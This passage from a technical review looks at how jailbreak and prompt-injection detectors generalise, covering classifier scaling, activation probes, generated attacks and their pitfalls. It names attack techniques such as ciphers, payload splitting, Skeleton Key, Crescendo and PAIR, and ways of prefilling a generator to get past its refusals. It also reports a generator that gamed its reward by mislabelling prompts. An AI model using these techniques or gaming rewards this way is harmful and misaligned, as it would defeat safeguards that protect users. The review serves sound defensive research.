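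The second system is better evidence. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku into one classifier for prompts and another for outputs, both focused on chemical weapons, and used them to guard a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested it on 5,681 held-out jailbreak attempts built from techniques and transformations that the training data didn't include. Some used entirely new jailbreaks, and others targeted systems with classifiers. The guarded system blocked 95% of the attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Refusals on 5,000 real conversations rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more compute.

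This is good evidence that synthetic data can prepare a detector for strategies it hasn't seen. But the remaining 5% isn't the system's miss rate on new strategies in general. The 5,681 attempts combined a smaller number of techniques and asked only ten questions, so they are equivalent to far fewer than 5,681 independent tests. Sharma and colleagues also chose the two thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak data set, which included the held-out attempts. This makes the result somewhat optimistic, though the effect is probably small because they tuned only two thresholds. The false-positive rate also depended on the topic. It was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

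Harmless data contributed to the gains too. When Sharma and colleagues removed the data generated from the harmless rules but kept a fixed pool of other harmless text, robustness fell by more than 40%. Leaving out any one of three groups of harmless topics (ordinary chemistry, everyday subjects, and dangerous subjects unrelated to chemistry) also lowered performance.

### How those classifiers improved with scale

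Sharma and colleagues ran three scaling experiments, measuring in each the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-positive rate.

| What they increased | What they trained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the classifier | Five sizes of model from the Claude 3 Sonnet series, on the same data | Larger classifiers caught more |
| Amount of training data | Claude 3.5 Haiku, on subsets of the data | More data gave substantial improvements |
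| Number of transformations | Classifiers trained on a quarter of the full amount of data | More transformations generally helped |

In the last two experiments, more examples and more strategies both helped. The transformation experiment also suggests that variety matters even without more text. But a transformation isn't always a new strategy. Translation into a rare language could count as one, while paraphrasing mostly supplies new wording.

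Sharma and colleagues plotted their results but didn't report a fitted formula, and they varied one quantity at a time. The trends therefore don't show how many extra examples would help as much as one extra transformation, or whether more examples become less useful once the number of transformations is fixed.

Oddly, the output classifiers did better on the held-out attempts than on attacks like those in training. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the unfamiliar transformations changed the prompts, which the output classifiers never read, so the answers they judged weren't necessarily unfamiliar. Second, early experiments indicated that the held-out set contained more jailbreaks that confuse the guarded model, making its answers less coherent and perhaps more suspicious.

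A team might need training data from fewer strategies if its detector reads the model's outputs. Instructions for making a nerve agent look much the same whether the user obtained them through a story or a cipher, provided the answer arrives in plain text. Many strategies then become nearly one strategy for the detector, and $B$ is small. This advantage disappears if the attacker gets the model to disguise its answers, as some attackers did against the later version of the system.

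### More data sets for a small detector

*GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) reports how a detector changed over a series of development versions. The detector combines three small neural networks with about 47 million parameters in total, and its developers believed varied data would matter more than a larger model. The table gives changes in F1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Regularisation means penalties and similar methods that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely.

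| Change | Effect on F1 |
|---|---|
| Adding data sets with other languages, techniques and subtler attacks | From 0.46 to 0.87 |
| Stronger regularisation on the same data | Up by 0.048 |
| Removing data sets with restrictive licences | Down by about 0.16 |
| Training longer on the remaining data | Up by 0.023 |

Adding new sources helped far more than trying to get more out of the old ones, and extra training couldn't fully make up for losing sources. However, the new data sets also added more examples, so Neves and colleagues didn't separate the effect of variety from that of volume.

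Later results were less consistent. The next version, with four more data sets, had the best score so far on one test, but its score on another fell from 0.87 to 0.74. The second test had only 50 prompts, all written by a language model. On a blind test of 200 prompts, half of them harmful, the final detector scored 0.714 at its best threshold, where it flagged 53% of the harmless prompts. A detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.667. GuardNet's development plausibly illustrates the value of varied sources, but it is weak evidence of how large that value is.

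### What 24 examples taught a classifier

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* compared the two kinds of growth more directly. It trained a classifier on up to 4,212 synthetic prompts and held out three types of attack: obfuscation (encoding the instruction), payload splitting (dividing it between two variables that the model must rejoin) and attacks in other languages. The classifier was 100% accurate on a random split and 75.5% accurate on the test with held-out types.

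More examples of the known types made no clear difference. Accuracy on that test was 76.2% with a quarter of the training data, slightly higher than with all of it. But adding 24 examples of obfuscation and payload splitting raised the score on the coverage test from 66.7% to 96.5%.

The classifier needed the examples much more for obfuscation than for payload splitting. Without any, it already caught 88.1% of payload-splitting attacks but only 18.2% of obfuscated ones. A team adding strategies should therefore start with those its detector misses, because adding ones it already catches helps little.

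With so few examples, the classifier might have only memorised their templates. To check, the study drew the 24 examples from half of the available phrasings for obfuscation, two of its five encodings, and some of the connecting phrases and variable names for payload splitting. The test attacks used only the other components. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 97.6%, and the classifier caught every attack. So the gain carried over to wording and variants, such as encodings, that were absent from the examples.

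A further test of what the classifier had learned used 200 prompts in formats absent from the data set, such as binary code. Half of the prompts were harmless.

| Prompts in new formats | Judged correctly without the 24 examples | Judged correctly with them |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded attacks | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Encoded harmless instructions | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Split attacks | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Split harmless instructions | 76.7% | 35.3% |

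The classifier had learned to flag any encoded text. Its accuracy, averaged over attacks and harmless instructions, fell from about 58% to 53% on encoded prompts and from about 86% to 68% on split prompts. The earlier tests didn't show this because none of their harmless prompts were encoded or split.

This shortcut may be acceptable for some services. If hardly any customers write in binary, a rule against binary stops those attacks and blocks few harmless prompts. But many programmers paste encoded text into a chatbot for legitimate reasons, and the training data had no harmless prompts in these formats to prevent the shortcut. When a strategy is added to the training data, harmless uses of it should therefore be added too, as the theory of learning from many tasks also assumes.

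The gains may not extend beyond synthetic text either. Without the 24 examples, the classifier caught 22.2% of 60 human-written injections from a public data set. Another DeBERTa classifier, trained on a different part of that data set, caught 98.3%.

### Detectors trained on no jailbreaks at all

Some detectors are trained with $K = 0$, on harmless prompts and plain harmful requests but no requests that use a jailbreak strategy. If such detectors worked well, a team might need few or no jailbreaks.

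In *Alert*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) built a detector on the idea that a jailbreak still contains the harmful request and that some of the model's early activations still respond to it. The detector reads two sets of activations inside the model's fourth layer, before the model multiplies them together. It gives less weight to tokens whose activations are far from those of ordinary prompts, so that strange text in a jailbreak template doesn't outweigh the request. Two small classifiers then score the result.

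Alert was tested on three attack methods (AutoDAN, Adaptive and CodeChameleon), each applied to three sets of harmful requests. The test sets were about half attacks. Alert's mean accuracy was 96.3% with Llama 3, 94.4% with Mistral and 90.0% with Vicuna, while several other detectors did little better than guessing under the same conditions. Alert's lowest accuracy among its 27 results was 68.4%, for AutoDAN attacks on Vicuna.

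Jailbreaks influenced the design, even though the classifiers didn't train on them. Lin and colleagues chose the fourth layer after comparing the model's activations on harmless prompts, harmful requests and AutoDAN attacks, and they used jailbreaks again to find activations that separate attacks from harmless prompts. So AutoDAN is not a wholly unseen strategy for Alert. Accuracy on a half-and-half test set also doesn't show how many attacks Alert would catch at a false-positive rate of 1%.

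*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes MTK, the detector with stored examples, which tracks how a prompt's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. A harmless prompt stays close to other harmless prompts, while a jailbreak tends to start near harmful requests and then move towards harmless ones, which helps it avoid a refusal. MTK learns the normal path from harmless prompts and flags unusual paths, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks.

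Zhang and colleagues reported a mean AUC of 0.94 over ten attacks on Llama-2. They also reported that MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary harmless prompts and 2% of harmless but alarmingly worded prompts, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake.

Tehabsim and colleagues re-tested MTK in *Beyond AUROC* and found similar AUCs, but MTK caught a much smaller share of attacks once they set the threshold on real users' prompts. They also trained a linear probe on MTK's 1,600 stored examples, which again include no jailbreaks. The table averages the results over twelve attack families.

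| Guarded model | MTK, AUC | MTK, caught at 5% false positives | MTK, caught at 1% | Probe, AUC | Probe, caught at 5% | Probe, caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% |

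The false-positive rates are targets, and the actual rates differed slightly. At the stricter target, the simple probe beat MTK on three of the four models but missed more than half of the attacks on all of them. Detectors trained without jailbreak data do learn something that carries over to jailbreaks, but these two don't catch enough attacks to protect a service on their own. Tehabsim and colleagues didn't test Alert, so it could do better or worse than these two at low false-positive rates.

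General language models can also act as detectors when asked whether a prompt is harmful. In Neves and colleagues' blind test, Mistral-7B did better than GuardNet, catching 87% of the harmful prompts and flagging 19% of the harmless ones. But Phi-3 flagged 87% of the harmless prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B caught only 28% of the harmful ones. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they prompted with no examples, with instructions to reason first, or with 32 examples. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks than Claude did with any of these prompts, and they added less computation.

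### When the model already knows what to refuse

Training on plain harmful requests worked much better in *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The method makes a model refuse more attacks, rather than detecting them, by strengthening or weakening the output of a fifth of its attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens). The training set had only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. The harmful prompts were either all of one type or split equally among three, and the test covered nine types on five models.

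| Harmful training prompts | Attacks refused |
|---|---|
| 15 plain requests | 96.44% |
| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 98.32% |
| 15 GCG attacks | 97.18% |
| Five of each | 96.58% |

Variety made almost no difference here, and the mixture did slightly worse than human-written jailbreaks alone. More examples did help. With 20 harmful prompts of each type, the share refused rose from 96.58% to 99.05%. On the model OpenChat, refusals of PAIR attacks, which none of the training sets included, rose from 82.1% to 92.3%. But more examples also increased refusals of harmless prompts with alarming words, from 10.1% to 13.0% on average.

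These results are weaker evidence against the case for more strategies than they seem, because AttentionSwitch had an easier task than most detectors. The models had already learned to refuse, and without any defence they refused between 43% and 87% of the test attacks, or 71% on average. A few prompts may be enough to strengthen refusal that already works across strategies. The test was also less varied than its nine attack types suggest, because six of them use optimised token sequences.

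The model's earlier safety training may have made $B$ in the formula small. If so, a detector that starts from a model with good knowledge of harmful requests might need fewer strategies than one that starts from scratch. But Obidov and colleagues measured refusals, and showing that a detector built on the same models behaves the same way would require a separate test.

### Adding a strategy can weaken detection of others

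Adding a strategy can make a real detector worse, although in the formula it never makes the estimate less precise. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 harmful examples that MTK stores with prompts built like the optimised-string attacks it often missed. These replacements didn't overlap with the test attacks. As a control, they replaced the same 200 examples with ordinary harmful requests. Each time, they refitted the detector and reset the threshold to allow 5% false positives. They averaged each result over three sets of stored examples.

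| Guarded model | Optimised-string attacks caught, control | With the new examples | Other eleven families caught, control | With the new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100.0% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100.0% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

On three models, the new examples let MTK catch all or nearly all of the attacks they targeted. On Llama-3 and Vicuna, they also lowered its detection rate on the other attack families by more than six percentage points. On Mistral, they didn't improve detection of the targeted attacks, and MTK lost most of its ability to catch the others.

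MTK may be unusually sensitive to which examples it stores, because it compares every prompt with them. Changing only the stored examples, and not the test prompts, took it from detecting none of the optimised-string attacks on Mistral to detecting all of them. A detector that adjusts many weights may be better able to learn a new strategy without losing an old one. But any detector with a fixed false-positive rate can still lose some old attacks. If the new strategy makes it score more harmless prompts highly, the team has to raise the threshold, and attacks that scored just above the old threshold will get through.

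A team should therefore recheck every known strategy after adding one, rather than rely on the average. On Vicuna, the mean over all twelve families rose from about 51% to 53%, although the eleven other than the added one got worse.

### An experiment that separates the two numbers

None of the experiments above varied $K$ and $n$ together while measuring error on held-out strategies. A grid experiment would do this by training the same detector on every combination of several values of each. A natural formula to fit to the results extends the power law with a floor:

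$$E(K,n) = c + a\,K^{-\alpha} + d\,(Kn)^{-\beta}$$

Here $E$ is the miss rate on held-out strategies. The second term falls only when the team adds strategies, and the third falls as the total number of attacks grows. For any fixed $K$, more examples can't bring $E$ below $c + aK^{-\alpha}$. This formula is a proposal modelled on the variance formula, and a real detector might not follow it.

The table illustrates the grid with invented values: a floor of 2%, $a$ = 60%, $d$ = 80%, and both exponents equal to 0.5.

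| Strategies | 16 examples of each | 64 examples of each | 256 examples of each | Floor for this number of strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.0% | 37.0% | 34.5% | 32.0% |
| 16 | 22.0% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 17.0% |
| 64 | 12.0% | 10.8% | 10.1% | 9.5% |

Three of the nine training sets contain 1,024 attacks each. The miss rate is 34.5% for the set with four strategies, 19.5% for the one with 16 and 12.0% for the one with 64. Because these sets are the same size, comparing them tests the value of variety without relying on the formula. If the miss rates had been equal, only the total number of attacks would matter, and collecting new strategies would waste money.

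A team that instead increased both, from 4 strategies with 16 examples each to 64 strategies with 256 examples each, would see the miss rate fall from 42.0% to 10.1%, but it couldn't tell which increase was responsible. GuardNet's developers had this problem when they added data sets that were both new and large.

The experiment needs several precautions beyond those for an ordinary learning curve.

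- The team should test every cell on the same held-out strategies, and forty would be a reasonable start. If $B$ is 0.04, the average miss rate over 40 strategies still has a standard error of about three percentage points, but comparisons between cells are more precise because they share the same 40.
- It should draw the training strategies at random, at least ten times for each value of $K$. With only four strategies, the result depends heavily on which four they are.
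- The strategies need to come from many families. Wu and Wei's wrappers would supply plenty of templates, but most of them may behave like variants of a few strategies.
- Each strategy should come with harmless prompts in the same format, in training and in testing.
- Every cell should use the same set of harmful requests where possible. If sets with more strategies also contain more varied requests, the experiment will credit strategies with a benefit that came from requests.

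The team can test the formula by refitting it without the results for the largest value of $K$ and then predicting those results. With ten draws for each cell, the invented grid would take 90 training runs. These runs are quick for a linear probe, because the team computes the activations only once. For a guard model, the team could start with the three sets of equal size, which would take 30 runs.

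## Training on attacks written by language models

The largest cell of that grid needs 64 strategies with 256 examples each, more than many teams have collected. A language model can write the missing attacks cheaply and quickly, and it can cover requests that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, such as those for help with a nerve agent. How much these attacks help a detector depends on what the language model varies and how many of them are usable.

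### What the generator varies

| What varies | Example | What the training set gains |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The magician's story, rewritten around picking locks | More examples of a strategy |
| Wording | The same story in the past tense | More examples, often close to the original |
| Combination | The magician's story with a plea that the user will lose a job | New mixtures of known strategies |
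| Strategy | An approach that the generator finds by trial and error | Possibly a new strategy |

Most generators vary several of these at once. It is hard to confirm that a generated strategy is new, because an approach found by trial and error may be a familiar one in different words.

### One example and a thousand imitations

*Rapid Response*, from 2024, tested a case in which a developer has seen one successful attack from each of six strategies and wants to quickly block other attacks that use the same strategies. It used a technique called proliferation, in which a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, summarised the strategy behind each observed attack and wrote attacks of the same kind for different harmful requests. The model made 1,000 attempts per strategy.

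The tests used new requests, both in the observed form of each strategy and in an unseen variant.

| Strategy | Observed form | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model refines the request | Adds misspellings, translated words and stray characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides an altered request in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add warnings instead of refusing | Also dictates how the answer should begin |
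| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of compliance | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Escalates over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Caesar cipher or character codes | Morse code |

Five defences used the observed attacks and their imitations to protect GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

| Defence | How it uses the attacks | Performance on variants |
|---|---|---|
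| Fine-tuned guard | Trains the guard model Llama Guard 2 on them | Best overall, with a small loss |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match them | Larger loss |
| Embedding classifier | Fits a logistic regression to their embeddings | Larger loss |
| Guard with examples | Shows the guard model the five most similar attacks | Small loss |
| Defence prompt | A language model writes a reminder to append to the user's prompt | Sometimes better than on observed forms |

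On average across the guarded models, the fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the observed forms and more than 15-fold on the variants. Refusals of harmless WildChat prompts barely rose.

The imitations accounted for much of this. Without them, the guard trained on repeated copies of each observed attack, and the average attack success rate across both kinds of test was 12%. With 1,000 attempted imitations per strategy, it was about 1.3%. The training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples, not from longer training. The imitations also roughly halved attack success rates against the text patterns and the embedding classifier, but hardly changed the rate against the defence prompt. A better generator helped the fine-tuned guard less than more imitations did. Going from the weakest generator (8 billion parameters) to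 the strongest (405 billion) lowered the guard's attack success rate by about 40%, though some of the steps in between raised it.

These results are weak evidence about new strategies, because every test attack used one of the six strategies the guard had trained on. Some variants were also closer to the training data than they look. The misspellings, translated words and stray characters added to PAIR attacks were already part of the ReNeLLM attacks, and the encoded Crescendo messages combined two strategies that the guard had trained on separately. Training on five strategies and testing on the sixth would have been a much harder test.

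The guard may also have learned shortcuts. Its training attacks came from programs and language models, while its harmless prompts came from real users. The test data had the same division, so a guard that partly relied on recognising machine-written text would still have done well. The many-shot attacks allowed an even simpler shortcut. They succeeded only after the experimenters added a sentence to each message telling the guard model that the message was safe, so a guard could catch all of these attacks by looking for that sentence.

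In the later prompt-injection experiment, 24 added examples taught a classifier to catch unseen encodings, which supports part of the result. But that classifier also flagged most harmless encoded instructions. *Rapid Response* measured false alarms only on WildChat, where harmless encoded instructions are probably rare, so its guard could flag most of them too.

### Combining tactics from real conversations

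*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used a language model to recombine tricks that people had already invented. It started with 16,854 prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations, all of which a moderation tool had flagged and a lightly safety-trained model had answered harmfully. The researchers identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 of these prompts. GPT-4 then searched the whole set for these tactics and new ones, and found 105,438 instances. The researchers grouped those with similar definitions into 5,688 clusters.

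These tactics are smaller than strategies in the sense used here, so the 5,688 clusters don't amount to 5,688 strategies. One tactic, for example, is putting a content warning before the harmful text, and the average prompt contains about six tactics.

WildTeaming creates an attack by sampling several tactics and having a language model apply them to a plain harmful request. The table compares WildTeaming with two other attack methods on 159 harmful requests to the model Vicuna. Attacks count as distinct if the similarity of their embeddings is below 0.75.

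| Method | Requests with a successful attack | Average success at finding one to five distinct attacks in 30 tries | Average similarity of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTeaming | 93.1% | 88.1% | 0.53 |
| PAIR | 94.3% | 59.5% | 0.53 |
| AutoDAN | 89.3% | 19.4% | 0.97 |

The three methods have similar results in the first column, but AutoDAN scores almost exactly 20% in the next, which is what a method would score if it always found one attack and never a second. A thousand AutoDAN attacks would add far less variety to a training set than a thousand from WildTeaming.

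The researchers used WildTeaming to build a data set of 262,000 prompts and responses for training models to refuse. It includes harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, which a detector also needs. The researchers didn't train a detector on this data set, so the comparison shows that the attacks are varied but not that they improve detection.

### A probe trained on a million passages

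In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues built a cyber-misuse probe for Reflection AI's model Beam, using generated data on a much larger scale. Their red-teaming agent receives a harmful objective and a description of a computer system, then tries to get a model to pursue the objective. It can reword its requests, alter what the model's tools return, and go back to an earlier point to try something else. Its prompt lists attack tactics. On 100 harmful objectives with up to 256 queries each, the agent succeeded on 84% and PAIR on 54%.

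The training set has just over a million labelled passages. Of the 52,387 training conversations, 17,212 came from the red-teaming campaign, 7,181 from outside vendors, and 27,994, more than half, from deployment, so the probe is not a test of synthetic data alone.

The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test set when its threshold was set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. Kimi K3, a general language model used as a monitor, caught 72.7%. Some of the probe's lead comes from flagging more passages overall, since it also flagged 10.8% of harmless passages, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the probe's performance depended heavily on where the test conversations came from.

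| Source of test conversations | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming campaign | 92.1% | 0.2% |
| Deployment | 72.7% | 1.3% |
| Gray Swan, a vendor | 77.0% | 1.8% |
| Handshake, a vendor | 93.2% | 3.6% |

The probe missed 7.9% of harmful conversations from the campaign and 27.3% of those from deployment. A team that tested only on its own generated attacks would have underestimated the miss rate in deployment by more than a factor of three.

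Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks by Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which adapts to the model it is attacking. Of Shade's 15,507 attempts on Beam, 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged all but 87 of the successful attacks by the end of the answer, which leaves a success rate of 0.56%. The 87 missed attacks were spread over 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours Shade had tried to elicit.

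This is a large reduction on attacks from outside the probe's own red-teaming campaign. But the training set also included attack data from Gray Swan. Shade had also attacked Beam without the probe, so it got no feedback on which attempts the probe would flag. An attacker who could see the probe's decisions would probably succeed more than 0.56% of the time.

### Simulated tools and other models' text

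Having a language model invent the output of an agent's tools takes less work than building a working computer system for every attack, but in long sessions the invented output can contradict earlier events. Alfano and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on simulations still works when the tools are real. They also compared plain requests with adversarial ones, and conversations generated by Beam with ones generated by DeepSeek V4.1. The scores below are AUCs computed only over false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is still random guessing and 1 is perfect.

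| Test conversations | Trained on the same kind | Trained on the other kind |
|---|---|---|
| Real tools | 0.903 | 0.892 |
| Simulated tools | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| Adversarial requests | 0.917 | 0.910 |
| Plain requests | 0.935 | 0.934 |
| Generated by Beam | 0.926 | 0.897 |
| Generated by DeepSeek | 0.919 | 0.926 |

Training on simulated tools instead of real ones barely hurt the probe's performance on real tools. The loss was about 0.012, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.025 to a gain of 0.001. Training on another model's text mattered more. This is called off-policy training, because the guarded model processes words that it didn't write. The probe always read Beam's activations, but training on DeepSeek's conversations instead of Beam's caused a clear but modest loss of 0.029 on Beam's own conversations. Training on Beam's conversations caused no loss on DeepSeek's.

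However, all six comparisons stayed within one campaign. On deployment and vendor conversations, a probe trained only on the campaign scored 0.698, while one trained on slightly fewer passages from a mixture of all sources scored 0.836. The kinds of request and their settings apparently differ more between the campaign and real use than between simulated and real tools.

Training on generated text can still work well for human text when the concept is broad. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on text by GPT-4o to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as medical questions. The method is the same as for a jailbreak detector, though the target is different. Their best design had a mean AUC above 0.95 on four data sets, three of them human-written. At a false-positive rate of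 1%, though, it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases in the final tests, compared with 55% for the best language model monitor. Adding 32 examples from the setting where the probe would run improved it significantly, so the generated data had lacked some useful information.

### What generated data added to two guard models

Two studies compared guard models trained with and without generated data. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple, 2025) used a classifier with 300 million parameters. Language models paraphrased existing prompts and wrote new ones, up to a million in total, half of them unsafe. A separate experiment used only the original training data, after removing examples that the classifier kept getting badly wrong. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

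| Training data | ToxicChat | OpenAI Moderation | WildGuard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.2 | 63.2 | 82.9 | 84.6 |
| With 100,000 generated prompts | 58.9 | 62.7 | 77.6 | 85.9 |
| With 500,000 generated prompts | 56.0 | 66.1 | 79.6 | 86.7 |
| With 1,000,000 generated prompts | 55.4 | 64.7 | 85.5 | 88.1 |
| Original, cleaned | 58.9 | 64.8 | 86.7 | 98.8 |

Adding more generated prompts steadily improved results only on HarmBench, which contains no safe prompts, so a classifier could improve there just by flagging more prompts. On ToxicChat, which consists of real users' prompts, the first 100,000 generated prompts improved results, but the next 900,000 made them slightly worse. On all four tests, cleaning the original data worked at least as well as adding a million generated prompts.

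Generated data looks better when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike F1, doesn't depend on the threshold. On ToxicChat, this area rose from 0.44 to 0.67 with 100,000 generated prompts, but only to 0.56 with a million. With cleaning, it was 0.43.

Filtering the generated prompts helped much more than generating more of them. When Ilin and colleagues kept only the prompts whose embeddings were close to those of real ToxicChat examples, F1 rose from 55 to 77. The filter needs some real examples for comparison, so generated prompts can't entirely replace real ones.

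The other study, *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025), describes a guard model for the games platform Roblox. One language model read the platform's rules and wrote prompts meant to get around them, three others answered, and further models judged the answers. The resulting examples made up 45% of the 384,233 used for training. Without them, F1 fell from 79.6 to 20.3 on Roblox's own test, from 70.3 to 49.2 on OpenAI Moderation and from 89.5 to 84.9 on WildGuard's prompts.

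The drop on Roblox's test is strong evidence that generated data can teach a guard model new rules, because Roblox restricts things that public safety data rarely covers, such as asking for donations or directing users to other sites. The drop is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because only five of the 2,872 test examples are in the category that includes jailbreaking. Removing the generated data also shrank the training set by almost half, so some of the smaller losses may come from having less data overall.

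### Near-duplicates

Imitations of the same attack resemble one another, so they make a training set look larger than it is and can make a test too easy. Suppose a team has 100 observed attacks and generates 49 imitations of each, for a total of 5,000 (invented numbers). If it sets aside a random fifth for testing, the chance that the training set contains no other version of a given test attack is about $0.2^{49}$, which is effectively zero. The learning curve then measures how well the detector recognises other versions of attacks it has seen.

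To avoid this, the team should put each observed attack and all its imitations on the same side of the split. It should also report how many observed attacks it started with and how many distinct attacks remain after removing close matches. Embedding similarity, which WildTeaming used to count distinct attacks, can find many of the duplicates. But it may treat two encodings of one request as unrelated, so the resulting count isn't a count of strategies.

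### The generator's style as a shortcut

If a generator writes attacks and harmless prompts differently, a detector can learn the difference in style. When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied too much on particular words. They then had GPT-4o invent situations first and write messages about each in various tones, lengths and languages. They also discarded messages that a simple word-counting classifier could label from giveaways such as "minor" or "trivial".

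Ilin and colleagues used uncensored language models to write unsafe prompts and censored ones to write safe prompts. This was riskier because their classifier could have learned to tell which kind of model wrote a prompt instead of whether the prompt was safe. They didn't test for this, but if it happened, it would help explain why adding more generated prompts improved results on ToxicChat so little.

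A detector can easily learn to recognize wording instead of harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary instructions, and the probes were more than 98% accurate on data similar to their training data. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content while keeping the sentence structure, for example turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless sentences. When GPT-4o also rephrased the sentences, the probes flagged at most 17%.

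Wang and colleagues studied plain requests from published data sets, so their experiment shows that probes rely on phrasing in general but doesn't show that they recognise a particular generator. It does suggest that a team using generated data could ask the same generator for harmless prompts with the same structure as its attacks and see how many the detector flags. The team can also train the detector on one generator's attacks and test it on another's, as Alfano and colleagues did with Beam and DeepSeek.

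### Wrong labels and failed attacks

Examples are easy to generate but still need labels, and most teams use another language model for this. Nandwana and colleagues checked GPT-4o against human experts before comparing their judges with it. GPT-4o caught 90.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 9.3% of acceptable examples. The table shows how 10,000 generated examples would be labeled at those rates, for different hypothetical shares of harmful examples.

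| Share really harmful | Correctly labelled harmful | Wrongly labelled harmful | Share of "harmful" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,518 | 467 | 9% |
| 10% | 904 | 841 | 48% |

The same judge can therefore produce good labels for one generator and nearly useless ones for another. Generating more data won't fix these errors if the judge keeps making the same kind of mistake. The errors can also be hard to notice. Alfano and colleagues used one labelling procedure for both training and test data, so the 93.1% measures agreement with that procedure. When they inspected passages from harmful conversations that the probe had flagged but the procedure had labelled harmless, many did look harmful.

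A generator that learns from the detector's mistakes can produce mislabeled training data. Ilin and colleagues trained one to write prompts that their classifier found difficult, and rewarded it according to the classifier's error. It soon learned to raise the error by writing safe prompts under the label "unsafe" and unsafe prompts under the label "safe". The classifier's F1 on ToxicChat was 68.6 without generated prompts. It fell to 57.2 when they added 10,000 prompts from a generator fine-tuned on difficult examples, to 56.6 when they also trained the generator with the reward, and to 47.0 after a second round with the reward. When they constrained the reward training less, the generator began repeating symbols and words.

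Some generated attacks have the right form but no longer ask for anything harmful. In one of the *Rapid Response* imitations, a request for bomb instructions became a request for a household emergency alarm. Such a prompt is still a useful example for a detector that should flag every attempt to override a model's rules, but it teaches a detector that should flag only harmful requests to raise false alarms. *WildTeaming at Scale* used two small classifiers to discard attacks that had drifted off topic or become too mild. On Vicuna, this lowered the average number of tries per successful attack from 3.64 to 2.46.

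### When the generator refuses

Most language models are safety-trained, so they refuse to write some attacks and soften others. They are most likely to refuse on the most dangerous topics, where the case for generated data is supposed to be strongest. Suppose a team requests 1,000 attacks about lock-picking and 1,000 about nerve agents, and the generator refuses 5% of the first and 80% of the second (invented rates). The team gets 950 attacks about lock-picking and 200 about nerve agents. If it then requests more attacks to reach 2,000 without checking their topics, most of the extra ones will be about lock-picking.

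Researchers have several ways to get around the generator's refusals. *Rapid Response* supplied the beginning of the generator's answer so it would continue instead of refusing, although some imitations still came out softened. *Constitutional Classifiers* used a model without safety training, which is mainly an option for developers who have their own. Others use uncensored public models, which may know less about the subject. For topics where few usable attacks remain, a team can have experts write the first examples and the generator vary them, as Ilin and colleagues did with their seed prompts.

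## Training on attacks collected from real use

Organic attacks are ones that people wrote while trying to break a system. They show what attackers do, and no language model has toned them down. But a team can't get more of them on demand, and each way of collecting them over-represents certain attackers and strategies.

### Who writes organic attacks

| Source | Who writes the attacks | What the source over-represents |
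|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Mostly ordinary users | Attacks that somebody noticed |
| Forums | Hobbyists who share prompts | Templates that anyone can reuse |
| Bug bounties | Security researchers paid for their reports | Attacks that meet the bounty's terms |
| Contests | Novices and experts | Whatever the scoring rewards |

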